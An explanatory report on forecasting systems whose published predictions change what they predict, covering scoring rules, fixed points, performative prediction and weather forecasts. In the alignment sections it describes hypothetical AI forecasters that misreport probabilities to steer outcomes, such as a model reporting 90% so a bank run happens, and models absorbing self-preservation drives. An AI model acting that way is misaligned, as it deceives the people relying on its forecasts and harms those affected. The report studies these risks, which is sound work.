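# When a Pure Forecasting System Has Something at Stake: Feedback, Reliance and Incentives in Prediction

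## What is a pure forecasting system, and what can be at stake in it?

A forecasting system takes a question about the future and returns a probability. For example, asked whether it will rain in Leeds on Saturday, it might answer 70%. A pure forecasting system does nothing else. It doesn't move money, send messages or open valves, so its answer has consequences only if a person or another machine acts on it.

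The most familiar pure forecasting systems predict the weather. On 1 July 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put a machine-learned model, AIFS ENS, into operation alongside its older physics-based one. Each run produces 51 slightly different forecasts (ECMWF, 2025). If 36 of them show rain over Leeds on Saturday, the estimated chance of rain is about 70%. ECMWF introduced a second version in May 2026.

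Hospitals use a more modest kind of forecasting system, the risk score. A readmission model estimates how likely a patient is to be readmitted soon after going home, and a high score can trigger extra follow-up care. The example comes from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on predictions that influence what they predict.

The newest kind is a language model that someone asks for the chance of an event, say a presidential election in Ukraine before any ceasefire with Russia. The better systems wrap the model in a procedure. The one from the company Cassi AI breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, filters what it finds, collects forecasts from several models and has a further model go over the reasoning before it settles on a number. That description is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached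 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's running test of AI forecasters against "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. On its index 100 is omniscience and 50 is what a forecaster gets by answering 50% to everything. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems 68.8, according to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

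The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, though, so that comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The forecasting platform Metaculus provides a more direct comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots there by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. People now have decent reasons to act on such systems' forecasts, and the problems this report covers start when they do.

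### Forecasts and projections

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, and it accounts for every uncertainty. A projection is a statement about what would happen if certain conditions held, and it leaves open whether they will. In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) call forecasts unconditional predictions and projections conditional predictions.

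For the winter of 2025–26, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran its COVID-19 model under two scenarios. One assumed that no variant would appear that could evade much of the population's immunity, and the other assumed that such a variant would arrive around the start of November. According to the CDC's *Scenario Modeling Methods*, such exercises explore "what-if" situations and do not aim to predict.

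Runge and colleagues point out that one can turn projections into a forecast by weighting each scenario by its probability, provided that the scenarios together cover the important uncertainties. In an invented example, hospitals overflow with probability 0.2 if no variant arrives and 0.5 if one does, and the chance of a variant is 0.3. The forecast is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29. We can check the 0.29 against what happens whether or not a variant arrives, but the 0.5 only if one does.

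People who confuse projections with forecasts wrongly blame the projection when its outcome doesn't occur. In 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected that millions would die of COVID-19 without social distancing. Governments acted, and deaths then fell short of the worst case. Record and Pershing (2020) observe in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* that this is normal for projections. The figure described a world without distancing, which did not come about.

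A conditional forecast can be correct without showing what the condition causes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could well be yes, because a bad economy in 2026 helps the opposition win and then persists. That forecast would be correct, but it gives no information about whether a Democratic victory harms the economy. A policymaker nearly always wants to know the causal effect, meaning what would happen if one changed the condition and left the rest of the situation alone. Even conditional forecasts were hard for AI forecasters, which did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025.

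### How to mark a forecast

We can check a system's probabilities over many forecasts by seeing whether it rained on roughly 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The weather on a single Saturday does not prove that day's 70% forecast right or wrong. Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. It can fail for mundane reasons. For example, developers often train machine-learned weather models to minimise mean squared error, which tends to smooth the forecast. The members of the ensemble then resemble one another too closely and, as ECMWF notes, the probabilities no longer match how often the events occur.

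Calibration is not enough by itself. If it rains on 40% of days, a system that returns 40% every single day is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone with a picnic to plan. Forecasters therefore use scoring rules, which give each forecast a mark once the outcome is known. A common one is the quadratic score, which Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write as

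S(p, i) = 2p_i − ‖p‖²

Here p is the list of the forecaster's probabilities for the possible outcomes, i is the outcome that occurred, p_i is the probability given to that outcome, and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. The formula is a rescaled Brier score.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 has the list (0.7, 0.3), whose squares add up to 0.58. The mark is 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it stays dry, so the average is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. If the forecaster exaggerates and reports 0.9, the squares add up to 0.82. The mark is then 0.98 for rain and −0.62 for a dry day, which averages 0.50. Exaggerating raises the mark on wet days, but the losses on dry days outweigh that gain. A timid report of 0.5 also averages 0.50.

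In general, if q is the list of true probabilities, reporting p instead of q lowers the average quadratic score by exactly ‖p − q‖², the squared distance between the report and the truth. In the example, this is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. A scoring rule is *proper* if no report scores better on average than one's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report scores worse. The quadratic score and the logarithmic score, log p_i, are both strictly proper.

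Developers also use these rules to train models. The standard training loss for language models is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, and ECMWF trained its AIFS-CRPS model on a proper score for continuous quantities such as temperature.

All of this rests on an assumption that is easy to miss. Throughout the example the chance of rain stayed at 0.7, whatever number the forecaster announced. For rain that is safe. For a run on a bank it is not, because depositors read the news. Oesterheld and colleagues drop the assumption and find that the report with the best expected score is then, in general, no longer the honest one. (Whether an honest report even exists in such a case is a separate question, about what mathematicians call fixed points.)

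### The case that there is nothing to align

A forecasting system is *aligned* if what its makers select it for, and what it then does, fit what the people affected want. The word is usually used a little more narrowly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes misalignment as outputs that systematically steer decisions towards outcomes other than those that developers and users intend. That leaves out a patient given a readmission score, who is neither developer nor user but has more at stake in the score than either.

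Talk influences people, so few are persuaded by the crude argument that a pure predictor raises no question of alignment because it only talks. That argument still motivates much of the interest in *oracle AI*, the proposal to build advanced AI systems that only answer questions. Some of the older work on oracles was about how to confine a hypothetical, fully formed superintelligence.

Bengio and colleagues have a much better argument, which does not depend on the box. They start from the reason people fear capable AI, which is that staying switched on and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal, so systems that pursue goals tend to seek both. A system with no preference among outcomes would not have that reason to seek either.

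They then distinguish predicting consequences from choosing an output for the sake of its consequences. A predictor can model liars and schemers, and even forecast what will happen after its own answer is released, while that answer depends only on the data, the prior assumptions and the model. To get such a predictor, they would train it on a fixed body of data and never let the results of its released answers affect which version of the model is kept. They call a predictor trained this way *disinterested*.

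They argue that a pure forecasting system is unlikely to become dangerous by accident, because the serious harms they have in mind would require many wrong answers that fit together, sustained across many questions. Such patterns are very rare among all the predictors that training might produce, and nothing in the training searches for them.

This argument is strong because it allows that the predictor may be very capable, may understand people and may foresee its own influence. But it depends entirely on how developers train the system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that if developers used outcomes after release as a training signal, for example by choosing among saved versions of a model according to their errors in the field, they would create pressure to steer the world. The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. So knowing that a system "only forecasts"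 tells us little about whether it is under pressure to steer the world. Two systems with identical inputs and outputs can differ in this respect, depending on how their developers used the results of earlier forecasts.

### Four conditions

People arguing about whether a predictor has something at stake often shift between different claims. The table sets out four of them. The division is this report's own, though parts of it closely resemble distinctions in the literature.

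| Condition | It holds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | people make decisions from the forecast, and the decisions matter to someone | A farmer puts off the harvest because of a 70% chance of rain. |
| Feedback | releasing the forecast changes the probability of the event | Nurses follow up a patient with a high readmission score, and the patient stays well. |
| Steering incentive | the scoring, training or selection of the system pays for forecasts that move the outcome | A newspaper keeps whichever bank-run model proves most accurate after publication. |
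| Steering disposition | the system in fact chooses its forecasts for their effects | A model that puts the chance of a bank run at 30% reports 90%, because the headline will bring the run about. |

People confuse consequences and feedback more than any other pair. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative paternalism*, offers two terms that help to separate them. A theory, model or prediction is *generically performative* if spreading it has any effect on the world. It is *reflexively performative* if the effect reaches the thing it describes and so changes how well the description fits. The theory of nuclear fission had an enormous effect by helping engineers to build bombs, but it didn't change how atomic nuclei split. When traders at the Chicago Board Options Exchange adopted the theory of option prices, however, the market came to resemble the theory more closely.

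The match with the table is close but not perfect. Consequences are somewhat narrower than generic performativity, since they require a decision that matters to someone. Feedback is reflexive performativity applied to forecasts of events, and the machine-learning literature usually calls such forecasts *performative*. They can be self-fulfilling, as when an economist's announcement that a bank run is likely helps to cause one, or self-defeating, as when an alarming epidemic forecast persuades people to stay at home.

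Weather forecasts are the standard example of predictions that have consequences without feedback. People respond to them all the time but do not measurably change the weather by doing so, as Record and Pershing note.

Feedback can also occur with no steering incentive. Suppose that a hospital fits its readmission model once, to old records, and never revises it. The follow-up care changes what happens to patients, but no part of the model's training rewards it for that. (If anything the model will look worse, since the patients it flagged keep failing to come back.)

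A forecasting system has an incentive to influence outcomes when someone scores it on outcomes it can influence. The quadratic score shows why. An honest forecast scores 0.58 on average when the chance of the event is 0.7, and 0.98 when the chance is 0.99. A rain forecaster gets the higher score only when the weather happens to be that predictable. But a forecaster whose announcement could raise the chance of a bank run to 0.99 would get the higher score by making the announcement. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz making a similar point: to be certain where someone will be tomorrow, you have to put them there.

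An incentive does not guarantee a disposition. The newspaper in the table has set up an incentive to steer even if every model it tries only fits old data. A disposition can also arise without an incentive. Bengio and colleagues worry that language models learn human drives, including self-preservation, just by imitating human text. Such a model might shade its forecasts towards some outcome even though no score ever rewarded it for doing so. One can look for a steering incentive by reading the training procedure, but finding a steering disposition requires studying the model itself.

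## Can a forecast that changes its own outcome still be accurate?

The best-known example of a forecast that changes its own outcome is fictional. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes the Last National, a flourishing bank in 1932, where depositors queue to withdraw their money because of a rumour that it is insolvent. No bank can repay all its depositors at once, so the queue endangers the bank, and the sight of it brings more depositors. The bank fails by the end of the next day. It had been solvent, and Merton insists that it would have lasted for years without the rumour.

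The rumour was false as a description of the bank's accounts on Wednesday morning, but correct as a forecast that the bank would fail that week. Merton, a sociologist, defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He called the self-defeating kind a "suicidal prophecy". He complained that when a false prophecy comes true, the prophet cites what happened as proof of having been right all along.

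So a forecast can come true even if the forecaster had no foresight. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) proposes testing for this by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. This is hard to tell with banks, because a failure caused by panic looks the same from outside as one caused by insolvency. Economic historians try to separate the two by checking whether a bank's earlier finances, together with shocks to the economy, predicted its failure. Panic is a plausible explanation only for the failures that these don't predict. A forecaster's track record can't separate them. If nine in ten of the banks given a 90% chance of failing do fail, the forecaster may have judged their accounts well, or depositors may have withdrawn their money because of the forecast.

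### When a correct forecast must exist

Self-defeating forecasts seem harder to make accurate. If drivers avoid a road because the forecast predicts a jam there, the jam never forms. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this sort of reason, according to Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025).

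*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. Herbert Simon did the same that year for election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog. Both treated the published forecast as one of the causes of the event. Let the response function f(p) give the true chance of the event once the forecast p is public. A forecast is correct, with its own effect included, if f(p) = p, which makes it a fixed point of f.

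Suppose the chance of a jam on some road is 0.9 − 0.6p, where p is the published forecast. If nobody expects a jam, the chance is 0.9, but publishing 0.9 keeps so many drivers away that it falls to 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36. Publishing 0.36 doesn't work either, because fewer drivers stay away and the chance rises to about 0.68. The accurate forecast solves p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5625, because publishing that number keeps just enough drivers away to make the chance of a jam 0.5625.

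Grunberg and Modigliani, like Simon, relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but a simpler argument works for a single probability. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the graph of f cannot be below the diagonal f(p) = p at p = 0 or above it at p = 1. If the graph has no jumps, it must therefore touch or cross the diagonal somewhere, and wherever it does, the forecast is correct. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to forecasts over many outcomes. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of *private* prediction, meaning forecasts that nobody announces.

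The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the traffic example, suppose only half the drivers respond to the forecast, so the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.3p. The correct forecast is now about 0.69. A forecaster who overestimated the public's trust and published 0.5625 would see jams 73% of the time.

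In Palacio-Vera's model, this is less worrying in some situations and more worrying in others. "Hermits", such as drivers choosing a road, do the opposite of what they expect others to do, while "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run, do the same as they expect others to do. If there are enough hermits and they revise their expectations after each mistake, a correct public forecast is possible even when the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it, provided a correct private forecast is also possible. With trackers, a public forecast can be correct as long as everyone believes it, even when no correct private forecast was available.

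In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Three correct forecasts for one bank

Sometimes the difficulty is that there are too many correct forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank. The readers react, and the true probability becomes

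f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these is a fixed point. The chance of a run is 10% if the newspaper prints 10%, and 90% if it prints 90%. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, but depositors would care a great deal which one the newspaper printed.

Now suppose the newspaper doesn't know the response function. It publishes a forecast, finds out how likely a run really was (say, from many similar banks) and publishes that figure next time. Whether its forecasts approach a fixed point depends on the slope of f there, because each round multiplies a small error by that slope. The slopes are 0.4 at 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. Errors near 0.1 and 0.9 therefore shrink, while errors near 0.6 grow by more than a fifth per round.

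| Rounds of correction | Starting at 0.55 | Starting at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

The two newspapers start ten percentage points apart and follow the same honest procedure. One newspaper's bank ends up fairly safe, while the other's will almost certainly suffer a run. Neither newspaper was trying to influence the outcome. The forecast of 0.6 is as correct as the other two, but a newspaper would stay there only if its forecast were exactly 0.6.

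An outsider who checked either newspaper's later forecasts would find no fault with them. Calibration cannot show that a different forecast would have been equally accurate and much better for the depositors. (A forecaster out to maximise its score would generally choose none of the three, which is a separate problem.)

This cannot happen if people react weakly enough. If the size of any change in f is at most k times the size of the change in p, for some fixed k below 1, then f has exactly one fixed point, by Banach's fixed-point theorem, and repeated correction converges to it from any starting point. The traffic example satisfies this condition because its slope is −0.6. The forecasts run 0.9, 0.36, 0.68, 0.49, 0.61 and so on, overshooting by less each time as they approach 0.5625.

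### Where no correct forecast exists

The theorem also requires f to have no jumps, and people's decisions often create them. Suppose a city publishes the chance of a water shortage next month, and officials ban hosepipes whenever the forecast is 0.5 or more. Any forecast below 0.5 is wrong because no ban follows and the true chance is 0.8, while any forecast of 0.5 or more is wrong because the ban lowers the chance to 0.2. If the city corrects its forecast each month to match the chance that the last one produced, it will alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

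The city has enough information to publish two correct *projections*, 0.8 without a ban and 0.2 with one. But no *forecast* it publishes can be correct, because officials use the forecast itself to decide whether to impose the ban. If they based that decision on the no-ban projection instead, they would impose the ban, and a forecast of 0.2 would be correct.

Real officials may respond less mechanically, with a ban becoming steadily more likely as the forecast rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The jump then disappears, so the theorem applies again and 0.5 is a correct forecast. But because the slope there is −6, a city that starts at any other forecast won't reach 0.5 by repeatedly publishing the true chance that its last forecast produced. If it started at 0.51, the true chance would be 0.44, and after publishing that it would go back to alternating between 0.8 and 0.2.

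*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) illustrates the problem in its purest form with a box that has a red light and a green light. The box is wired to flash red when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green when someone feeds it "red". It is easy to build, and no prediction revealed to it can be right. More data, faster computers or greater intelligence would not help a predictor that has to reveal its answer before the box acts. Intelligence can help a forecaster find a fixed point, meaning a forecast that still comes true after it is revealed, but only if one exists. If there isn't one, someone has to change what the forecaster publishes or how people use it.

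### Models that produce their own data

Most forecasting systems that affect people make many individual predictions rather than publishing a single number. A bank, for instance, may use a model to estimate each loan applicant's risk of default. If the bank charges higher interest to applicants with high estimates, they become more likely to default. The bank later retrains the model on the records of those loans, so the new training data depends partly on the old model's estimates.

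*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave this situation its standard mathematical form. In it, θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* D takes each θ to D(θ), the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people use a model with those parameters. It extends the response function from single forecasts to whole models, and it also covers changes in the cases themselves, as when applicants close a few credit lines to look more creditworthy.

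Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a case z, a mark for which lower is better. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

In this formula, θ appears in both the loss and the data, so the "best" model can mean two things. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own use produces. Retraining it on that data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest possible performative risk, where each model is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce.

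Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each case has a feature X, either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's original bias and ε is how strongly the prediction moves the coin. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = +1. The performative risk here is the average squared error.

| Model | θ | Prediction | True chance | Performative risk |
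|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | μ = 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The stable model gives the exact chance of heads. The optimal model overstates it by almost seven percentage points but has a lower squared error, because the overstated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. The two models differ whenever ε is above zero, and the stable one is the better choice for someone who wants to know the chance of heads.

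The stable model is also easier to recognise than the optimal one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that one can certify a stable model by retraining on the data it produces and checking whether anything changes. Certifying an optimal model requires comparing it with every other model on the data that each of those models would produce, and nobody has collected that data.

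### When retraining settles

Developers usually retrain a model when it starts to go wrong, rather than setting out to find a stable one. In the coin example, retraining works very well: θ goes from 0.2 to 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, and quickly converges to 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues asked when retraining can be relied on to reach a stable model, and their answer involves three constants.

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the world reacts to the model. If the parameters change by a distance d, the data may shift by at most εd. They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, which treats a distribution as a heap of sand and adds up how much sand has to move how far to turn one heap into the other.
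- The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its best model. Moving a distance d away from the best model costs at least γd²/2.
- The smoothness β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.

They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is smaller than γ/β. The argument is roughly that if two models a distance d apart are both put into use, the data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the two retrained models are at most βεd/γ apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, they are closer together than the old ones were. If it is 0.5, the distance to the stable model falls by at least half in each round, and seven rounds remove more than 99% of it.

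Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of these conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the loss is a straight line, so it has no curvature. The loss is then always lowest at one end of the permitted range, and retraining keeps jumping between 1 and −1, however little the model affects the data.

It is hard to say how far this applies to an actual bank or hospital. A developer chooses the loss and can therefore work out γ and β, but ε depends on how people respond to the model, which the developer usually learns only by using it. ε also depends on how many people rely on the forecasts and how heavily (researchers study a forecaster's influence as "performative power"). The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever happened before, which seems wrong for depositors who have already lived through a false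 alarm.

### A stable model can be the worst one

Even when retraining settles on a stable model, that model may be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that every stable model lies within a certain distance of every optimal one, but that distance can be as large as the whole range of possible models. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all possible models.

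In their example, the model is a single number θ, and using it produces data z = εθ. The loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. When β and γ are 1, ε is 0.75 and θ lies between −1 and 1, the best model for given data z is θ = z. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so a model that starts at 1 moves to 0.75, then to 0.56, and eventually approaches 0. The performative risk, which is the loss on the data the model's own use produces, is −0.25θ². It rises from −0.25 to −0.14 after the first retraining and about −0.08 after the second, and it approaches 0, the worst possible value. Each retraining fits the model better to the latest data but makes it perform worse in use.

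This happens whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which the theorem on retraining still holds. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to people in an online echo chamber, whose ideas sound convincing mainly because everyone around them repeats those ideas. They propose first estimating how the population responds to different models, and then choosing the model with that response in mind.

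Ordinary scoring rules have the same problem as losses like −βθz + γθ²/2, which nobody uses to score forecasts.

### Calibrated and useless

Perdomo (2025) revisited Morgenstern and Simon's question without assuming that the response function is continuous. The paper showed that a forecaster allowed to randomise can always find forecasts that match the outcomes they influence, and can do so efficiently from data.

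The method adapts algorithms for an apparently harder game, in which an opponent sees the forecaster's probability in each round and then picks the outcome. Some of these algorithms keep their forecasts calibrated over the long run however the opponent plays, so they can also handle any public response. Perdomo runs such an algorithm for n rounds on real-world outcomes, keeps the n forecasting rules it used, and answers each new question with one picked at random. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

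In the city with the hosepipe bans, a forecaster of this kind would announce 0.499 in about half of the months and 0.5 in the rest. The city imposes a ban only when the forecast is 0.5, so shortages occur in half of all months, and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated when rounded to the nearest percentage point. But each forecast is far from the true chance of a shortage, which is 0.8 when the forecast is 0.499 and 0.2 when it is 0.5. The errors cancel out because the forecasts are too low about as often as they are too high.

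Perdomo's guarantee is similar. The forecasts can pass every test that treats nearly identical forecasts nearly alike. To the tester, the outcomes look just like tosses of coins weighted according to the forecasts, so the tester would naturally infer that the forecaster is very good and has no influence on the outcomes.

Perdomo then shows that a forecaster can have such a record and still predict poorly. Suppose that the true chance of an event is p + 0.01 for forecasts p up to 0.5 and p − 0.01 for forecasts above it. No single forecast equals the chance it produces, so the calibrated forecaster randomizes between 0.5 and a number just above it. The event then happens half the time, and the average squared error is 0.25, the same as from always announcing 50%. This is the worst performative risk available. If the forecaster announced 0 instead, the event would occur only 1% of the time and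 the squared error would be 0.01. The calibrated forecaster is also performatively stable, so the example reproduces Miller and colleagues' result with ordinary squared error and a binary event.

Perdomo therefore concludes that a good forecaster in such a setting has to steer the outcome as well as match it. This is correct for squared error but incomplete as advice, because forecasts of 1 and 0 score equally well, even though a forecast of 1 makes the event almost certain and a forecast of 0 almost rules it out. If the event is a bank failure, the choice between them matters a great deal. Perdomo notes that one can write a loss that rewards a particular outcome directly, but then someone has to decide which outcome to reward, and the system is no longer judged on accuracy alone.

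### Changing people while learning about them

The results so far mostly ignore a practical problem. Developers train a model on a sample and then use it on everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask what happens when the sample, the wider population or both react to the forecasts. They give the example of a company that tests a route-planning app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area.

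In the worst case, the San Francisco drivers trust the app and behave as it predicts, while the other drivers do the opposite. The San Francisco drivers' behavior makes the model look excellent, and retraining makes it look even better. The company could not have told from its test data that the other drivers would react this way.

Rodemann and colleagues derive upper limits on how much worse a model can do on the population than on its sample. These limits generally rise with the share of people in the sample whose data changed after the forecasts. This creates a trade-off between changing people and learning about them. For example, an employment office that uses its forecasts to help more job-seekers will have less reliable evidence about future job-seekers.

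Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with German labour-market records. Employment offices can use a model to predict who will stay unemployed for long and then offer those people training, which makes the forecast wrong if it works. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. Treating these changes as responses to the forecasts, Rodemann and colleagues calculated with 95% confidence that the model's logarithmic loss on the whole population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.3. Sampling error accounted for only 0.01 of that, and the reactions for the other 0.29. Although only 3% of the sample was counted as reacting, the guarantee is rather weak, since a forecaster who answers 50% to every question has a logarithmic loss of 0.69.

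These figures are worst-case guarantees, so the actual error could be much smaller. The data included no record of real forecasts, so Rodemann and colleagues had to supply the model themselves. In a second exercise, they simulated offices that sent between 1% and 50% of job-seekers to training, and assumed that everyone who went found work. The guarantee weakened as the share sent to training grew.

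For the best guarantee, they advise developers to keep the first model instead of retraining on the newest data, as is common. The first model learned from people who had not yet reacted to any forecast. The later data is still useful for estimating how strongly people react, and therefore how far the population is likely to shift when the model reaches everyone.

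## What is at stake in a weather forecast, which does not change the weather?

A developer who retrains a weather model has none of these worries. Apart from occasional cloud seeding, the same rain falls whatever forecasters published the day before, so the newest data is as good as the oldest. The response function f is flat, so only one forecast is correct.

The consequences of a weather forecast can still be fatal.

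### Deaths after a wrong temperature forecast

*Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) matched deaths recorded in the continental United States between April 2005 and July 2017 with the actual temperature on the day in the county where they occurred, and with the temperature the National Weather Service had forecast the day before.

Heat kills people whether or not it was forecast, so Shrader and colleagues had to separate the effect of the forecast from that of the weather. They compared days with similar actual temperatures, in the same county and at the same time of year, but with different forecast errors. Suppose two July days in a town both averaged 31°C, but the forecast was 31°C for one and 30°C for the other. If more people tend to die after forecasts like the second, the forecast is the likely reason. They also adjusted for rainfall, local trends and anything that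 affected the whole country on a given date. They counted deaths over six days so that a death brought forward by a day or two would not look like an extra one.

The comparison works only if forecast errors are close to random. That is plausible, because forecasters use what they know the day before, and the error is whatever they could not foresee. But unexpected humidity, for instance, might both cause a forecast error and kill people. Shrader and colleagues therefore added humidity, wind and air pollution to the analysis, and the results barely changed.

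The table gives the extra deaths per 100,000 people for each additional degree of error. An ordinary day has about 2.2 deaths per 100,000. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% significance level.

| Forecast average temperature | Each 1°C too cold | Each 1°C too hot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0°C | −0.005 | 0.013* |
| 0 to 15°C | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 15 to 30°C | 0.013* | 0.002 |
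| Above 30°C | 0.073* | 0.002 |

On the hottest days, a forecast one degree too cool adds deaths equal to about 3% of a normal day's total, while a forecast one degree too hot has no detectable effect. In freezing weather the pattern reverses, and forecasts that are too warm are the dangerous ones.

Forecasts that were wrongly extreme didn't save anyone, which matters just as much. If extra precautions always helped, forecasts that were too hot would save lives. Those lives could offset the deaths caused by forecasts that were too cool, and better forecasts would then save nobody on balance. Because the errors don't cancel out, accuracy saves lives. Shrader and colleagues estimate that making forecasts 50% more accurate, by halving the standard deviation of their errors, would save about 2,200 lives a year.

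That number is fairly uncertain. Its standard error implies a range of roughly 1,000 to 3,500, and it was 1,700 in Shrader and colleagues' 2022 draft. The hottest days account for surprisingly few of the lives saved, 46 a year, because there are only about six such days a year and forecasts for them are already the most accurate. Days between 15 and 30°C account for nearly 1,300. Each error on those days does little harm, but there are 188 such days a year. The estimate assumes that people would keep responding to forecasts as they do now. They might respond more if forecasts improved, since forecasts seem to affect deaths more strongly in counties where forecasts are usually accurate.

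### When a probability is high enough to act on

If the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, whether to hire a marquee depends on its cost and on the loss rain would cause without it. The cost-loss model is the standard way to decide. Protection costs C whether or not it rains, and prevents a loss L if it rains. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss without protection is pL. Protection is therefore worth buying when pL is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L.

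Suppose that two caterers can each hire a marquee for £200. Rain would ruin £1,000 worth of food at a wedding, but only £400 worth at a barbecue. The wedding caterer should hire the marquee when the chance of rain is above 0.2, and the barbecue caterer when it is above 0.5. This is what each would spend or lose, on average, over 100 days with a 30% chance of rain:

| | Always hires the marquee | Never hires it |
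|---|---|---|
| Wedding caterer | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| Barbecue caterer | £20,000 | £12,000 |

Suppose the forecaster replaces the probability with a yes-or-no rain warning, which both caterers obey. Issuing the warning on these days costs the barbecue caterer an unnecessary £8,000, and not issuing it costs the wedding caterer £10,000. No single warning suits both, but if the forecaster publishes "30%", each can do what suits them.

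Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, make the same argument about farmers. When there is a 30% chance that the first rains are a false start, planting may be too risky for a family that lives off its crop but reasonable for a neighbour with a secure job elsewhere. They prove that a calibrated probability serves such a mixed group better than a yes-or-no message made from it, if people understand the probability.

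### Forecasters who exaggerate

The mortality results contain a temptation. On very hot days, forecasts that are too cool cost lives and forecasts that are too hot apparently don't. A forecaster who cared only about deaths might therefore add a degree to every hot forecast, and this could work until the public noticed and began subtracting it. (Whether a forecaster may legitimately do this is a question about values.)

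Commercial rain forecasts have had a similar slant, known as *wet bias*. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 forecasts made for 42 American locations between November 2004 and January 2006. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. But its same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% roughly matched how often it rained.

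This kind of exaggeration can cost people money. Someone who can spend £10 to prevent a £100 loss should do so when the chance of the loss is above 10%. Over 100 days with a forecast of 20%, this person would spend £1,000 on protection, when doing nothing would have cost £550.

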